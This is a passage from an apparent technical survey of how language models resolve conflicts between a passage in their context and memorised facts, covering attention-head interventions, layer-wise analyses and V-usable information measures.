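More recent interventions suggest a different order of events. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick, 2026) tested models that accept both text and images. Each prompt contained a false statement in text, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo, followed by a question that either named the same thing or showed a picture of it. Asked which country a building was in, Gemma 3 12B gave the memorised answer 2% of the time when the building was named and 83% of the time when it was pictured. The gap varied a lot between models and kinds of question, and the larger Gemma 3 27B showed almost none.

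To explain the gap, Paraselli and colleagues intervened at the position of the name or picture in the question, not at the end of the prompt. They measured the model's preference as

$$M = \log P(y_p) - \log P(y_c)$$

where $y_p$ is the memorised answer and $y_c$ the one in the context. For pictured things, removing feed-forward outputs at those positions lowered $M$ considerably. The effect was largest in the early layers of Gemma and Qwen and around layers 9 to 14 in Ministral. For named things it was much smaller, as if these layers were hardly promoting the memorised answer in the first place.

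Paraselli and colleagues then stopped the name in the question from attending to the passage, which made the memorised answer much more likely. They repeated this while restoring the feed-forward outputs to their values in a normal run, and most of the increase disappeared. The passage evidently had its effect by changing the feed-forward outputs. When the name "Eiffel Tower" attends to the false statement early enough, the feed-forward layers contribute less of the memorised fact.

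The model seems to identify what a picture shows too late to connect it with the passage. Paraselli and colleagues tested this by copying the picture's representation from a later layer into the first one, which gave the model more layers to make the connection. The rate of memorised answers then fell close to the rate for things that are named instead of pictured.

In the common account, the model favors the context at first, and memory suppresses it later. In these experiments, the context suppresses memory, and the model answers from memory when that suppression fails. Both could happen in the same model, because Paraselli and colleagues didn't remove late feed-forward layers at the last position. The context may suppress memory even when the two don't conflict. *Three Regimes* cites a 2024 study of six models in which an irrelevant passage led the models, in over 60% of cases, to disregard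 answers they had learned.

### Context heads and memory heads

If attention delivers both answers to the last position, some heads may specialise in one or the other. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, looked for such heads using false statements about capitals. Suppose the context gives London as the capital of Poland. If $r$ is the vector that a head adds to the residual stream at the last position, its direct effect on the choice is

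$$r \cdot (u_{\text{London}} - u_{\text{Warsaw}})$$

where each $u$ is the column of the output matrix for that city. A positive value means that the head favours the answer in the context, and a negative value that it favours the memorised one. Yu and colleagues called these in-context heads (later papers call them context heads) and memory heads.

The formula measures only a head's direct contribution to the output, not its effect on later layers. To test whether the heads mattered, Yu and colleagues scaled the value vectors of individual heads, which determine what each head contributes. In Pythia 1.4B, multiplying the values of one memory head in layer 15 by −0.7 raised the share of context-based answers from 26% to 86.2% and cut memorised answers from 43% to 4%, over nearly 63,000 prompts. The negative factor makes the head lower the memorised capital's score instead of raising it, so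 this is a stronger intervention than removing the head.

It was much harder to push the model towards memorised answers. Amplifying the same head raised their share only to 50%. Yu and colleagues suggest that changing attention may not be enough when feed-forward layers hold the facts. The head also specialised in geography, with weights that mostly promoted place names. When the researchers applied the same scaling to CounterFact, which covers many kinds of fact, the model gave fewer answers from the context, fewer memorised answers and more invalid replies.

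Jin and colleagues built a method called PH3 on the same idea, but chose the heads by intervention. Their technique, path patching, measures one head at a time:

1. Run the model on the normal prompt and record the output of every head.
2. Run it again with the false capital replaced by a placeholder for an unknown word, and record the outputs again.
3. Run the normal prompt once more with every head fixed at its output from step 1, except the head under test, which gets its output from step 2.

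The head's score is the resulting drop in the model's preference for the context:

$$S_c = \mathbb{E}\big[(P(a_c) - P(a_m)) - (\tilde P(a_c) - \tilde P(a_m))\big]$$

Here $a_c$ is the answer in the context, $a_m$ is the memorised one, $P$ is the probability in the normal run and $\tilde P$ is the probability in step 3. For example, if "London" has a probability of 0.6 and "Warsaw" 0.3 in the normal run, and both have 0.4 in step 3, the head scores 0.3 and supports the context. A head with a negative score works against the context. To make the model follow its context, PH3 sets the outputs of the most negative heads to zero. To make it rely on memory, PH3 uses a corresponding score for memorised answers. Jin and colleagues warn that the removed heads may have other functions, so removing them could damage other abilities.

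Attention heads may specialise less in newer models. *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) found that a few heads contributed most to the competition between true and false statements. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) reproduced this result in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, but found much less specialisation in Llama 3.1 8B.

Researchers also disagree about what memory heads do. Some heads seem to store facts. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes a head in GPT-2 small that carries the name of a country to the last position and whose weights map some countries to their capitals. Others may help the memorised answer only by suppressing the answer in the context. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) considers the hypothesis that these heads suppress copying from the context in general. If the prompt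 correctly gives Warsaw as the capital of Poland, a head that recalls facts should make "Warsaw" more likely, while a head that suppresses copying should make it less likely.

### Heads that switch roles

An attention head may not have a fixed role. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) gave Google's Gemma 2B a false capital, either stated in a single sentence or argued for in a coherent paragraph. They removed heads one at a time and picked the four whose removal most increased the probability of the answer in the context in the single-sentence case. The table shows how removing each head changed the probability of each answer.

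| Head removed | Sentence: context answer | Sentence: memorised answer | Paragraph: context answer | Paragraph: memorised answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | −0.03 | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | −0.04 | +0.08 | −0.04 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.08 | −0.17 | +0.09 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.03 | −0.13 | +0.07 |

When the conflicting text was one sentence, removing any of the four heads made the model more likely to follow the context, so all four were memory heads by Jin and colleagues' definition. (Li, Chen and Tong call them context heads, because removing them promotes the context.) When the text was a paragraph, removing two of them had the opposite effect. Fouilhé and colleagues describe this as a switch of roles after a slight change in the conflict. A paragraph of argument is arguably more than a slight change, but a retrieval system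 would routinely return both kinds of text.

Removing whole layers did not have more consistent effects. Li, Chen and Tong removed the attention block, the feed-forward layer or both from each of the model's 26 layers, and tested each removal with no conflicting context, with a conflicting sentence and with a conflicting paragraph. The memorised answer became more likely in all three cases for only six of the attention blocks and one of the feed-forward layers, and never when both parts of a layer were removed.

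Removing many helpful heads can also be worse than removing a few. When a paragraph supported the false capital, the memorised answer had a probability of 0.03. This rose to 0.12 with the best head removed and 0.24 with the top three removed, but only to 0.14 with the top ten removed. A head's effect depends on its input, and removing earlier heads changes the input to later ones.

Li, Chen and Tong show how this could arise in a transformer with two layers and one head in each. The head in the second layer attends to a word it could copy from the context with a strength of $e^{C_1}$, and to the subject of the question with a strength of $e^{C_2}$. It writes the copied word with strength $C_3$ and the memorised fact about the subject with strength $C_4$. The model answers from memory if

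$$e^{C_1} C_3 < e^{C_2} C_4$$

and from the context otherwise. For example, if $C_1 = 2$, $C_3 = 1$, $C_2 = 1$ and $C_4 = 2$, the two sides are 7.4 and 5.4, so the context wins. If $C_2$ rises to 1.5, the right side becomes 9.0 and memory wins. The same head supplies both answers, so neither label fits it.

In this small model, removing one head can also counteract removing another. The second head needs information from the first to find the word to copy, and without it supplies the memorised fact instead. A researcher who wants the memorised answer might remove both heads because each had supported the context, but removing the second head then removes that answer. The proof concerns a highly simplified network, but the results in Gemma are causal evidence that labels assigned under one kind of conflict may not hold under another.

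### Conflicts between two memories

If memory overrides context in the late layers, conflicts between memorized facts, with no context supplied, might look different. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, created such conflicts by training four models on short biographies of invented people. For half of the people, the training data contained two versions that disagreed on one fact, such as which university the person attended. They also trained a second copy of each model on data without the contradictory versions.

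They used the logit lens to measure how uncertain each copy was after every layer. In GPT-2 XL, uncertainty fell the same way in both copies until layer 40 of 48. It then kept falling in the copy without contradictions but rose in the other. In the remaining models, the two copies also diverged only near the final layer.

Pham and colleagues backed this up by taking the output of one attention layer from the copy without contradictions, inserting it into the conflicted copy, and counting how often the answer switched to the other version. In every model, the layer that switched the most answers was among the last few. It switched 21% of answers in GPT-2 XL and between 59% and 67% in the other three. For conflicts about real facts, the best layers switched only 14% to 43%. They found no set of attention heads that handled conflicts in general, and they didn't test feed-forward layers.

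*Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) describes a similar pattern for old and new versions of a fact. The researchers copied one token's hidden state from a prompt with a cue about time into a prompt without one. In four models, copying the state in roughly the first 60% of the layers almost never changed the answer, but after a sharp transition it changed the answer much more often. The copied state includes everything earlier layers added to it, so the transition shows where enough information has accumulated to change the answer, but not which layer or component produced that information.

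When the prompt contains no passage, competition between answers in the late layers can't be caused by memory overriding the context. The last layers may select among competing answers whatever their source. A reversal near the end of the network is therefore weaker evidence that parametric memory is suppressing the context than it first appears.

### Information a model holds but may not use

A layer can also contain information about which source to follow but have little influence on the choice. In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) tested this by changing how authoritative a false claim sounded. One prompt read "The grass is definitely purple", and another attributed the same claim to an unverified rumour. Models followed the context much more often when the claim sounded certain.

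At each layer, the researchers averaged the hidden states for authoritative and doubtful prompts in which the claim was true, and took the direction $s$ from one average to the other. They then moved to false claims and swapped only the part of the hidden state that lay along this direction. For a doubtful prompt, the new state was

$$h'_L = h_L + (z_H - z_L)\,s$$

where $z_H$ and $z_L$ are the positions of the authoritative and doubtful states along $s$. They made the reverse swap as well.

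Swapping at eight layers in a single run had a combined effect, summed over the two swaps, of 68% of the gap between the two kinds of prompt in Qwen2.5 7B, 56% in Llama 3.1 8B and 30% in OLMo 2 7B. The maximum is 200%, because each swap could close the whole gap, so the average swap in Qwen closed about a third of it. Random directions had almost no effect. The direction therefore has a causal influence, but most of the effect of authority lies elsewhere or needs a different kind of intervention to reproduce.

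Swaps at single layers did far less. Shih and colleagues used two sets of questions, one about states and one about countries. A direction learned from one set could tell authoritative from doubtful prompts in the other almost perfectly at every layer. Yet the largest effect of a swap at any one layer was 0.038, while changing the wording shifted the rate of following the context by 0.454 for one set and 0.492 for the other. The effect may be small partly because the direction was learned from a different set of questions. In a separate test with eight layers, a direction learned from questions about colours closed only 9% of the gap on questions about materials, compared with 57% for a direction learned from questions about materials.

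## V-usable information: what a limited observer can extract

To measure how much a hidden state reveals about an answer, researchers first need a definition of information. The standard one comes from Claude Shannon's work in the 1940s. It measures uncertainty as average surprise, where an outcome with probability $p$ has a surprise of $-\log_2 p$ bits. If "Google" and "Apple" are equally likely, each has a surprise of 1 bit, so the uncertainty, or entropy $H(Y)$, is also 1 bit. The mutual information between a passage $X$ and the answer $Y$ is the amount by which seeing the passage reduces this uncertainty:

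$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

A passage that settles the question provides 1 bit.

This definition assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, give the example of a text that contains the hash of a user's password, followed by the words "The user's password is". A hash function turns a password into a scrambled string that is easy to compute but extremely hard to reverse. Only a few passwords produce any given hash, so an observer who could test every possible password could narrow the answer to those few. By Shannon's measure, the hash is therefore very informative about the next word, even though no known efficient predictor can use it.

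The same assumption makes mutual information a poor way to compare layers. A model computes each hidden state from the prompt without adding anything random, so no layer can have more mutual information with the answer than the prompt has. If different prompts always produce different states, every layer has the same amount as the prompt. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) point out in *Conditional probing* that giving every sentence its own number would preserve as much mutual information as the representations in the language model BERT, though the numbers would be far less useful.

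### Limiting the observer

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, solve this problem by restricting the observer to a predictive family $\mathcal{V}$, a set of allowed predictors. A predictor $f$ takes an input $x$, or an empty input $\varnothing$, and returns a probability for each possible answer. Its probability for the answer $y$ is $f[x](y)$. The V-entropy and the conditional V-entropy are

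$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[\varnothing](Y)\big], \qquad H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[X](Y)\big]$$

The V-usable information, written $I_{\mathcal V}(X \to Y)$, is the first of these minus the second.

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over all cases, and "inf" stands for infimum, the greatest lower bound. In effect, the observer tries every predictor in the family and keeps the lowest average surprise. If the average surprise can get arbitrarily close to a lower limit that no predictor reaches, the infimum is that limit. The observer may use one predictor with the input and another without it.

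Xu and colleagues add a requirement called optional ignorance. If a predictor in the family can return some set of probabilities, the family must also contain a predictor that returns those probabilities for every input. The observer can therefore always ignore $X$ and predict as well as it would without $X$, so usable information is never negative. Neural networks usually meet this requirement, because setting the weights on the input to zero makes the output the same for every input. If the family contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information.

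### The exclusive-or example

Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are fair, independent bits and $Y$ is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The two bits together determine $Y$, so they have 1 bit of mutual information with it, but neither bit alone has any. *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012) calls this the canonical example of information that exists only in a combination.

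Now restrict the observer to logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the inputs, $s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$, and gives $Y=1$ a probability of $1/(1+e^{-s})$. The four equally likely cases are:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $Y$ | Score $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | $b$ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | $w_1 + w_2 + b$ |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | $w_2 + b$ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | $w_1 + b$ |

The first two scores add up to $w_1 + w_2 + 2b$, and so do the last two. The average score is therefore the same when $Y$ is 0 as when it is 1, whatever the weights. Surprise is a convex function of the score, so spreading scores around a fixed average raises the average surprise. The best choice is therefore to give all four cases the same score. The best such score is 0, which gives a probability of 50% and a surprise of 1 bit. The observer can reach the same average surprise without seeing the inputs, so the usable information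 is 0.

Adding a small hidden layer lets logistic regression predict $Y$. Suppose the layer computes $h_1 = \max(0, x_1+x_2)$ and $h_2 = \max(0, x_1+x_2-1)$. Then $h_1 - 2h_2$ equals $Y$ in all four cases, and a logistic regression on the hidden layer can use the score $c\,(h_1 - 2h_2 - \tfrac12)$. With $c=10$, it gives the right answer a probability of 99.3%, for a surprise of about 0.01 bits. As $c$ grows, the surprise approaches 0 without reaching it, so the infimum is 0 and the usable information is 1 bit.

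The hidden layer is computed only from the two bits, yet usable information rose from 0 to 1 bit. Mutual information cannot increase this way, because $I(t(X);Y) \le I(X;Y)$ for any computation $t$ (the data processing inequality).

### Properties that hold and properties that fail

Xu and colleagues write that computation can create usable information, in violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) says there is no violation, because processing only makes existing information easier to use. The disagreement is mostly about wording. The inequality still holds for mutual information, but the exclusive-or example proves that its counterpart for usable information is false. Usable information can therefore rise from one layer to the next, and it can also fall if a layer leaves the answer in a form that the allowed predictors can't use.

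V-usable information also isn't symmetric, whereas the mutual information between $X$ and $Y$ is the same in both directions. An observer can easily compute a password's hash code from the password, but the hash code is practically useless for predicting the password. That example assumes that some functions are hard to reverse, but a simpler one doesn't. Let $X$ be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, let $Y = X^2$, and let each predictor return a bell curve of fixed width centred on a quadratic function of its input. The observer can compute $Y$ exactly from $X$. But the best centre for predicting $X$ from $Y$ is always 0, because $X$ is 0 when $Y$ is 0 and equally likely to be −1 or 1 when $Y$ is 1, so $Y$ has no usable information about $X$.

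Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024), in *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*, found a related asymmetry. In theory, an ideal observer would find a text equally surprising overall whether predicting it forwards or backwards. The language models they trained showed a small but consistent difference across languages and model sizes. Both failures matter for layer selection because Yuan and colleagues justify part of CaLE with identities that hold for mutual information.

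*Measuring Information in Text Explanations* (2023) notes that usable information is neither a lower nor an upper bound on mutual information. To see how it can be larger, suppose that $X$ shows the result of a fair coin flip and that every predictor must give one side a probability of 99%. Without $X$, the observer is badly wrong half the time, for an average surprise of 3.33 bits. With $X$, the surprise is 0.01 bits. The usable information is therefore 3.3 bits, although the mutual information is only 1 bit. If the family also contains a predictor that always gives each side 50%, the usable information falls to 0.99 bits. Adding predictors to a family can never raise its V-entropy, but it can lower the usable information, because the extra predictors may reduce the entropy more without the input than with it.

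Any statement about usable information is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the family of models extracting it. Xu and colleagues showed this with data representations trained to hide a sensitive attribute, such as race or gender, from one family of neural networks. The representations hid the attribute fairly well from that family, but other families could still extract it. Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice of family as a hypothesis about how a representation stores information. If the family is linear, for example, the hypothesis is that a weighted sum is enough to read the information.

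The measure also describes the best predictor in the family, which may not be the one in use. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) describes two systems that receive the same fully informative signal about a yes-or-no outcome. One predicts perfectly and the other is wrong half the time, but both have 1 bit of usable information relative to the same family of predictors. Similarly, a hidden state could contain plenty of usable information about "Google" while the model's later layers produce "Apple".

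In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) also object that limits on the family restrict the computation needed to run a predictor but not the computation needed to find it. Suppose someone encrypts thousands of messages with one secret key. A fast program with the key built in can decrypt them all. A family that contains every fast program contains this one, so the messages count as usable even to an observer who has no realistic way of finding the key. Finzi and colleagues would set a single limit on the computation used for training and prediction together.

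### Estimating it from examples

Researchers estimate V-usable information by training two models, because they can't average over every possible case or try every predictor. One model learns to predict the answer from the input, and the other from an empty string. The estimate is the difference between their average surprise on new examples. The examples must be new because a model can memorise the answers in its training data and then appear to extract more information than it can.

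Xu and colleagues prove a limit on the error. For their estimator, which averages over $N$ examples and uses the best predictors for those examples, the error is at most

$$4\,\mathfrak{R}_N + 2B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

with a probability of at least $1-2\delta$. Here $B$ is the largest size that a log-probability can have, and $\mathfrak{R}_N$ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the family can fit random noise. For 10,000 examples, $B=10$ in natural-log units and $\delta = 0.05$, the second term alone is 0.49, or about 0.7 bits. With a million examples it is 0.07 bits. The guarantee is useful for simple families and large samples, and much less so for a big neural network, which can fit a lot of noise.

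Training may also fail to find the best predictor. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to estimate how much information Etsy product listings contain about an AI agent's choices. They acknowledge that training such models is not guaranteed to reach the optimum. The estimate will be too low if the model given the input is poorly trained, and too high if the model given no input is poorly trained. Yuan and colleagues avoid training altogether by using the logit lens, which is fixed, to read hidden states, but this method has its own problems.

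### Usable information in a single example

An average over a dataset can hide large differences between examples. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, therefore define a pointwise version, PVI:

$$\text{PVI}(x \to y) = -\log_2 g[\varnothing](y) + \log_2 g'[x](y)$$

Here $g$ is the best predictor without the input and $g'$ is the best one with it. Averaging PVI over the distribution gives the V-usable information.

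One of their datasets, SNLI, consists of pairs of sentences. A model must decide whether the first sentence (the premise) entails the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. The three labels are about equally common, so without the sentences the right label has a probability of about a third and a surprise of 1.58 bits. If the sentences raise the probability to 90%, PVI is 1.43 bits. If they lower it to 5%, PVI is −2.74 bits. PVI can be negative because a particular input can still mislead the predictor that is best overall.

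Ethayarajh and colleagues used PVI to study which examples are difficult for a model and why. On SNLI, the examples that BERT got right had a mean PVI 3.03 bits higher than those it got wrong. Some of the lowest values came from errors in the datasets rather than in the model. For example, "Cynthia chewed." had a PVI of −3.5 bits in CoLA, a dataset of grammaticality judgements, where its label of "ungrammatical" is doubtful. Correlations between different models' PVI values were above 0.80 on SNLI but only 0.40 to 0.65 on CoLA.

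They also changed the inputs and retrained. Shuffling all the words in SNLI reduced mean PVI by less than 0.1 bits for each label, where the original means ranged from 1.06 to 1.31 bits. When BERT was given only the hypothesis, mean PVI was still around half the original value, although the task is supposed to require comparing two sentences. The people who wrote the hypotheses had evidently worded them in ways that hinted at the label. A question-answering test can have the same flaw if the question alone reveals the answer.

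To measure what one input adds to another, Hewitt and colleagues define conditional V-information:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(C \to Y \mid Q) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid Q) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid Q, C)$$

If $Q$ is the question and $C$ the passage, this is the information the passage adds for an observer who already has the question. Subtracting two separate measurements would not give the same result. In the exclusive-or example, an observer with a flexible enough family gets no information from either bit alone, but the second bit adds 1 bit of information for an observer who already has the first. Ethayarajh and colleagues applied the conditional measure to a dataset of offensive posts. A list of 50 potentially offensive words provided 0.490 bits about a post's label, compared with 0.724 bits for the full text. The words still added 0.482 bits for a model that already had the post's sentiment, so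 their value had little to do with sentiment.

### Deleting and shuffling parts of a long context

O'Connor and Andreas used the framework to find out which features of a long context help a model predict the next word. They trained models with the GPT-2 architecture from scratch on about 103 million words of Wikipedia. One model saw up to 512 tokens before the word it had to predict, and another saw 512 further tokens before those. They then trained a new model for each way of damaging the extra 512 tokens, such as shuffling the words. The share of the extra information that the damage removed is

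$$\mathcal{A} = \frac{I_{\mathcal V}(\text{full} \to Y) - I_{\mathcal V}(\text{damaged} \to Y)}{I_{\mathcal V}(\text{full} \to Y) - I_{\mathcal V}(\text{nearby only} \to Y)}$$

For example, if average surprise is 4.20 bits with only the nearby text, 4.10 with the full context and 4.12 with the damaged context, the damage removed 20% of the information that the full context added.

The table gives results for words up to 256 tokens after the damaged text (mid-range) and 256 to 512 tokens after it (long-range).

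| Change to the distant text | Mid-range loss | Long-range loss |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle all the words | 41% | 84% |
| Shuffle the order of three-word groups | 31% | 50% |
| Shuffle the words within each three-word group | 14% | 41% |
| Shuffle the order of the sentences | 17% | 14% |
| Replace it with earlier text from the same document | 55% | 69% |
| Keep only names and quantities | 39% | 31% |

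Sentence order mattered little at either distance, and the exact order of neighbouring words mattered little at mid-range. The models also used more than the general topic, since earlier text from the same document was a poor substitute for the actual context. Keeping only the nouns removed 20% of the information at mid-range, and keeping nouns and verbs removed 13%. According to the abstract, shuffling words within sentences and deleting everything but nouns each removed less than 15% at both mid-range and long range. The detailed results include larger losses, such as 55% at long range for a full shuffle within sentences.

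These are also shares of a small quantity. Extending the context from 256 to 768 tokens reduced perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, by roughly 4%, a gain of only about 0.06 bits per token.

At long range, the models predicted slightly better when the distant text contained only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. By definition, deleting words can't add usable information, because a predictor with the full text could ignore those words. O'Connor and Andreas suspect that the full-context model had overfitted and that shorter input gave it less to memorise. When they filled the freed space with more nouns and verbs from further back, long-range predictions became slightly worse, which is consistent with overfitting.

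Retraining a model for each change to the context makes a large difference. O'Connor and Andreas also took one model trained on ordinary text and altered its context only during testing. Deleting whole classes of words made its predictions considerably worse, even where the retrained models had lost almost nothing. The information was still available, but the model had never learned to use text in that form. The retrained models show what a family of predictors could extract, while the test-time result is closer to what a user of an existing model would experience.

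In most later studies of larger models, researchers corrupt the text without retraining the model. Barenholtz (2026), in *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language*, tested Llama 3.1 8B on text and speech in several languages. The order of earlier sentences made almost no difference beyond about 100 tokens, but their content still helped at distances of nearly 1,000 tokens. This agrees with the small effect of sentence order in the Wikipedia experiments.

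*Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) tested whether reasoning models could find the answer to a mathematics problem in a damaged chain of thought. On problems from the AIME 2025 contest, replacing the words with random ones reduced accuracy to between 0% and 2.67%, whereas shuffling the original words preserved 62% to 90%. AIME answers are whole numbers, so shuffling leaves them intact, and a model may be able to recognise the answer without following the reasoning.

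Word order matters more for many questions about a retrieved passage. Shuffling "Google, not Apple, makes this phone" keeps both names but removes the only indication of which is right. O'Connor and Andreas warn that their results might be very different for question answering. A change that removes almost no usable information on average over Wikipedia text could still remove all the usable information about the one word that answers the question.

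## Measuring what can be read from each layer

If a model's last layers lose information from a passage, a plot of usable information by layer should fall towards the end. Researchers have plotted such curves, but the shape depends on which predictor they apply to the hidden states and what it predicts.

### A probe for each layer

Ju, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *How Large Language Models Encode Context Knowledge?*, trained a linear classifier, or probe, on each layer of Llama 2 to recognise whether the passage the model had read supported a true or a false answer. They took 50 well-known facts, such as the occupation of the film director Mike Flanagan. For each fact, ChatGPT wrote passages supporting the true answer and passages supporting a false one, such as that Flanagan is a graphic designer. Llama 2 read one passage, then a question about the fact. For a given token of the question,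 the researchers estimated the V-usable information $I_{\mathcal V}(h_l \to Y)$ at each layer $l$, where $Y$ is the label "true passage" or "false passage" and $\mathcal V$ is the family of linear classifiers. This measures how much better such a classifier predicts the label from the layer's vector $h_l$ than from an empty input, which they represented with a vector of zeros. With two equally common labels, the maximum is 1 bit.

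Ju and colleagues preferred this measure to accuracy because most of their probes were already accurate. A probe that always gives the right label a probability of 60% is as accurate as one that always gives it 99%, but its average surprise is 0.74 bits, compared with 0.01 bits for the other probe.

At the last token of the question, the information generally rose from layer to layer. It reached a high level early in the 7B and 13B chat models, but in the 70B model it rose more slowly and dipped in the last few layers. Tokens that named the subject or the relation, such as "Mike" and "occupation", carried more information than other tokens in the lower layers but less in the upper layers.

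Ju and colleagues also invented a fact, the password of the president's laptop, so that the model could not rely on memorized knowledge. They used four random passwords with 100 passages for each, so the probe had four labels and the maximum estimate was 2 bits. In some prompts, irrelevant passages followed the one with the password. The table gives average estimates in bits for the 80-layer Llama 2 70B Chat.

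| Layers | No irrelevant passage | One | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–24 | 0.04 | 0.00 | −0.43 | −0.45 |
| 35–39 | 1.08 | −0.11 | −0.53 | −0.44 |
| 50–54 | 1.87 | 1.87 | 1.51 | 1.51 |
| 75–79 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.43 |

With no irrelevant passage, the estimated information halved between layers 50–54 and layers 75–79, yet the model still gave the right password almost every time. The position of the probe may explain this. The prompts seem to continue with "Answer:" after the question, so the late layers at the end of the question might be predicting that cue instead of the password.

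Ju and colleagues attribute the low values in the middle layers to interference from the irrelevant passages, but differences between layers may partly reflect how well the probes trained. True usable information can't be below zero, so an estimate of −0.53 means that the probe did badly on new passages. Each probe learned from about 320 passages, while a hidden state in this model has 8,192 numbers, so the probes could easily overfit.

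### The output matrix as a fixed reader

Yuan and colleagues use the logit lens as the reader for every layer and measure the probability of the answer itself, which is closer to the model's actual task than a label for the passage. If $p_l(Y)$ is the probability that the lens gives the answer at layer $l$, then

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid h_l) = \mathbb{E}\big[-\ln p_l(Y)\big]$$

The natural logarithm gives a result in nats, where 1 nat is about 1.44 bits. The other term of usable information, $H_{\mathcal V}(Y)$, is the same for every layer and cancels when comparing layers, so only $-H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid h_l)$ is plotted.

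Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.70 at layer 26 and 0.40 at the last layer. The surprise is $-\ln 0.70 = 0.36$ nats at layer 26 and $-\ln 0.40 = 0.92$ nats at the last layer, so the measured information falls by 0.56 nats. For a single case, the change is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities.

The curves come from CounterFact prompts, in which a true statement precedes a question about the same fact. Yuan and colleagues compared models of similar size, then several sizes of Llama. The measured information generally rose through the middle layers, then levelled off or fell. In the Llama models, it tended to be higher in the intermediate layers than at the end. Yuan and colleagues interpret this as a loss of contextual information that makes answers less faithful, which is why they chose an intermediate layer to amplify.

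Because the statements are true, though, the curves don't separate the effect of the passage from that of the model's memory. Researchers could isolate the passage's effect by measuring the same probability without the passage and subtracting the result.

### Adding up the layers with and without the passage

Kim, Lamb and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting LLM Hallucination Through Layer-wise Information Deficiency*, do make this subtraction, but for a different purpose. They want to detect questions that the passage doesn't answer. They also read every layer with the output matrix, but they score the words of the question, not those of the answer:

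$$\text{LI} = \sum_{l} \big[H_l(Q \mid \varnothing) - H_l(Q \mid C)\big]$$

Here $H_l(Q \mid C)$ is the average surprise per question token at layer $l$ when the passage $C$ comes first, and $H_l(Q \mid \varnothing)$ is the same average without the passage. If the passage doubles the probability of every question token at some layer, that layer adds 1 bit to the sum. The sum is called layer-wise usable information.

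Kim and colleagues tested the score on three question-answering sets, CoQA, QuAC and CondaQA, using Llama 3 and Phi-3 models with 3.8 to 14 billion parameters. The score separated answerable from unanswerable questions better than several alternatives, including the last layer's information alone and semantic entropy, which samples many answers and measures how much their meanings vary. Some single layers also separated the questions well, but not reliably. The extra run contains only the short question, so it adds 1% to 16% to the compute of a normal run, whereas semantic entropy requires about 100 times as much.

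Other results are less convincing. In a test of factual errors on SQuAD, the sum was 74.8% accurate, compared with 51.8% for an existing method applied to the last layer, but on NQ the figures were 55.9% and 55.2%. In another test, on 100 QuAC questions, the researchers added an instruction to each prompt. The average scores for answerable and unanswerable questions differed by only 0.001 with "Is this question answerable?" but by 0.184 with "Do you like your answer?" The second instruction's much larger effect is hard to explain if the score measures what the passage contributes.

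The sum also isn't an amount of information in the ordinary sense. Whatever an early layer writes to the residual stream usually stays there, so the sum can include the same information again at every later layer. The sum can also be far below zero. One prompt contained a story about a fish called Asta and the question "What was the name of the fish?". The last layer's information was 1.2 bits, but the sum over all layers was −6.8, so the other layers must have contributed about −8. The story should make the question easier to predict, so the negative sum probably arises because the output matrix decodes the intermediate states inaccurately and the story makes the decoding worse. The score may still be a useful detector, but its value at a given layer is weak evidence of what that layer contains.

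Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, adapted the score for conformal prediction, a statistical method that returns a set of answers instead of one. The user chooses an error rate, such as 10%. If new questions resemble the ones used for calibration, the set will then contain an acceptable answer at least 90% of the time. The procedure, which they published in April 2026, works as follows:

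1. Sample 10 to 50 responses to each question.
2. Compute the layer-wise sum for each response, using the response's own words as the target and comparing runs with and without the question.
3. Rescale the sums for each question to between 0 and 1, and average them over responses that give the same answer.
4. Average this with the share of responses that gave the answer.
5. Use the calibration questions to set a threshold, and return every answer that scores above it.

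For example, suppose that 12 of 20 responses choose option B and 8 choose C, and that the rescaled sums average 0.7 for B and 0.5 for C. B then scores 0.65 and C scores 0.45. With a threshold of 0.6, the method returns only B.

The gains were largest when the calibration and test questions came from different academic subjects, where the guarantee no longer holds. Across five models, the share of questions whose set contained no acceptable answer fell from 14.4% with an existing method, SConU-Pro, to 11.9%, and the average set shrank from 2.17 answers to 1.80. The gains were small when the calibration and test questions came from the same medical exam dataset. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the error rate fell from 23.2% to 22.6% and the average set from 1.70 answers to 1.63.

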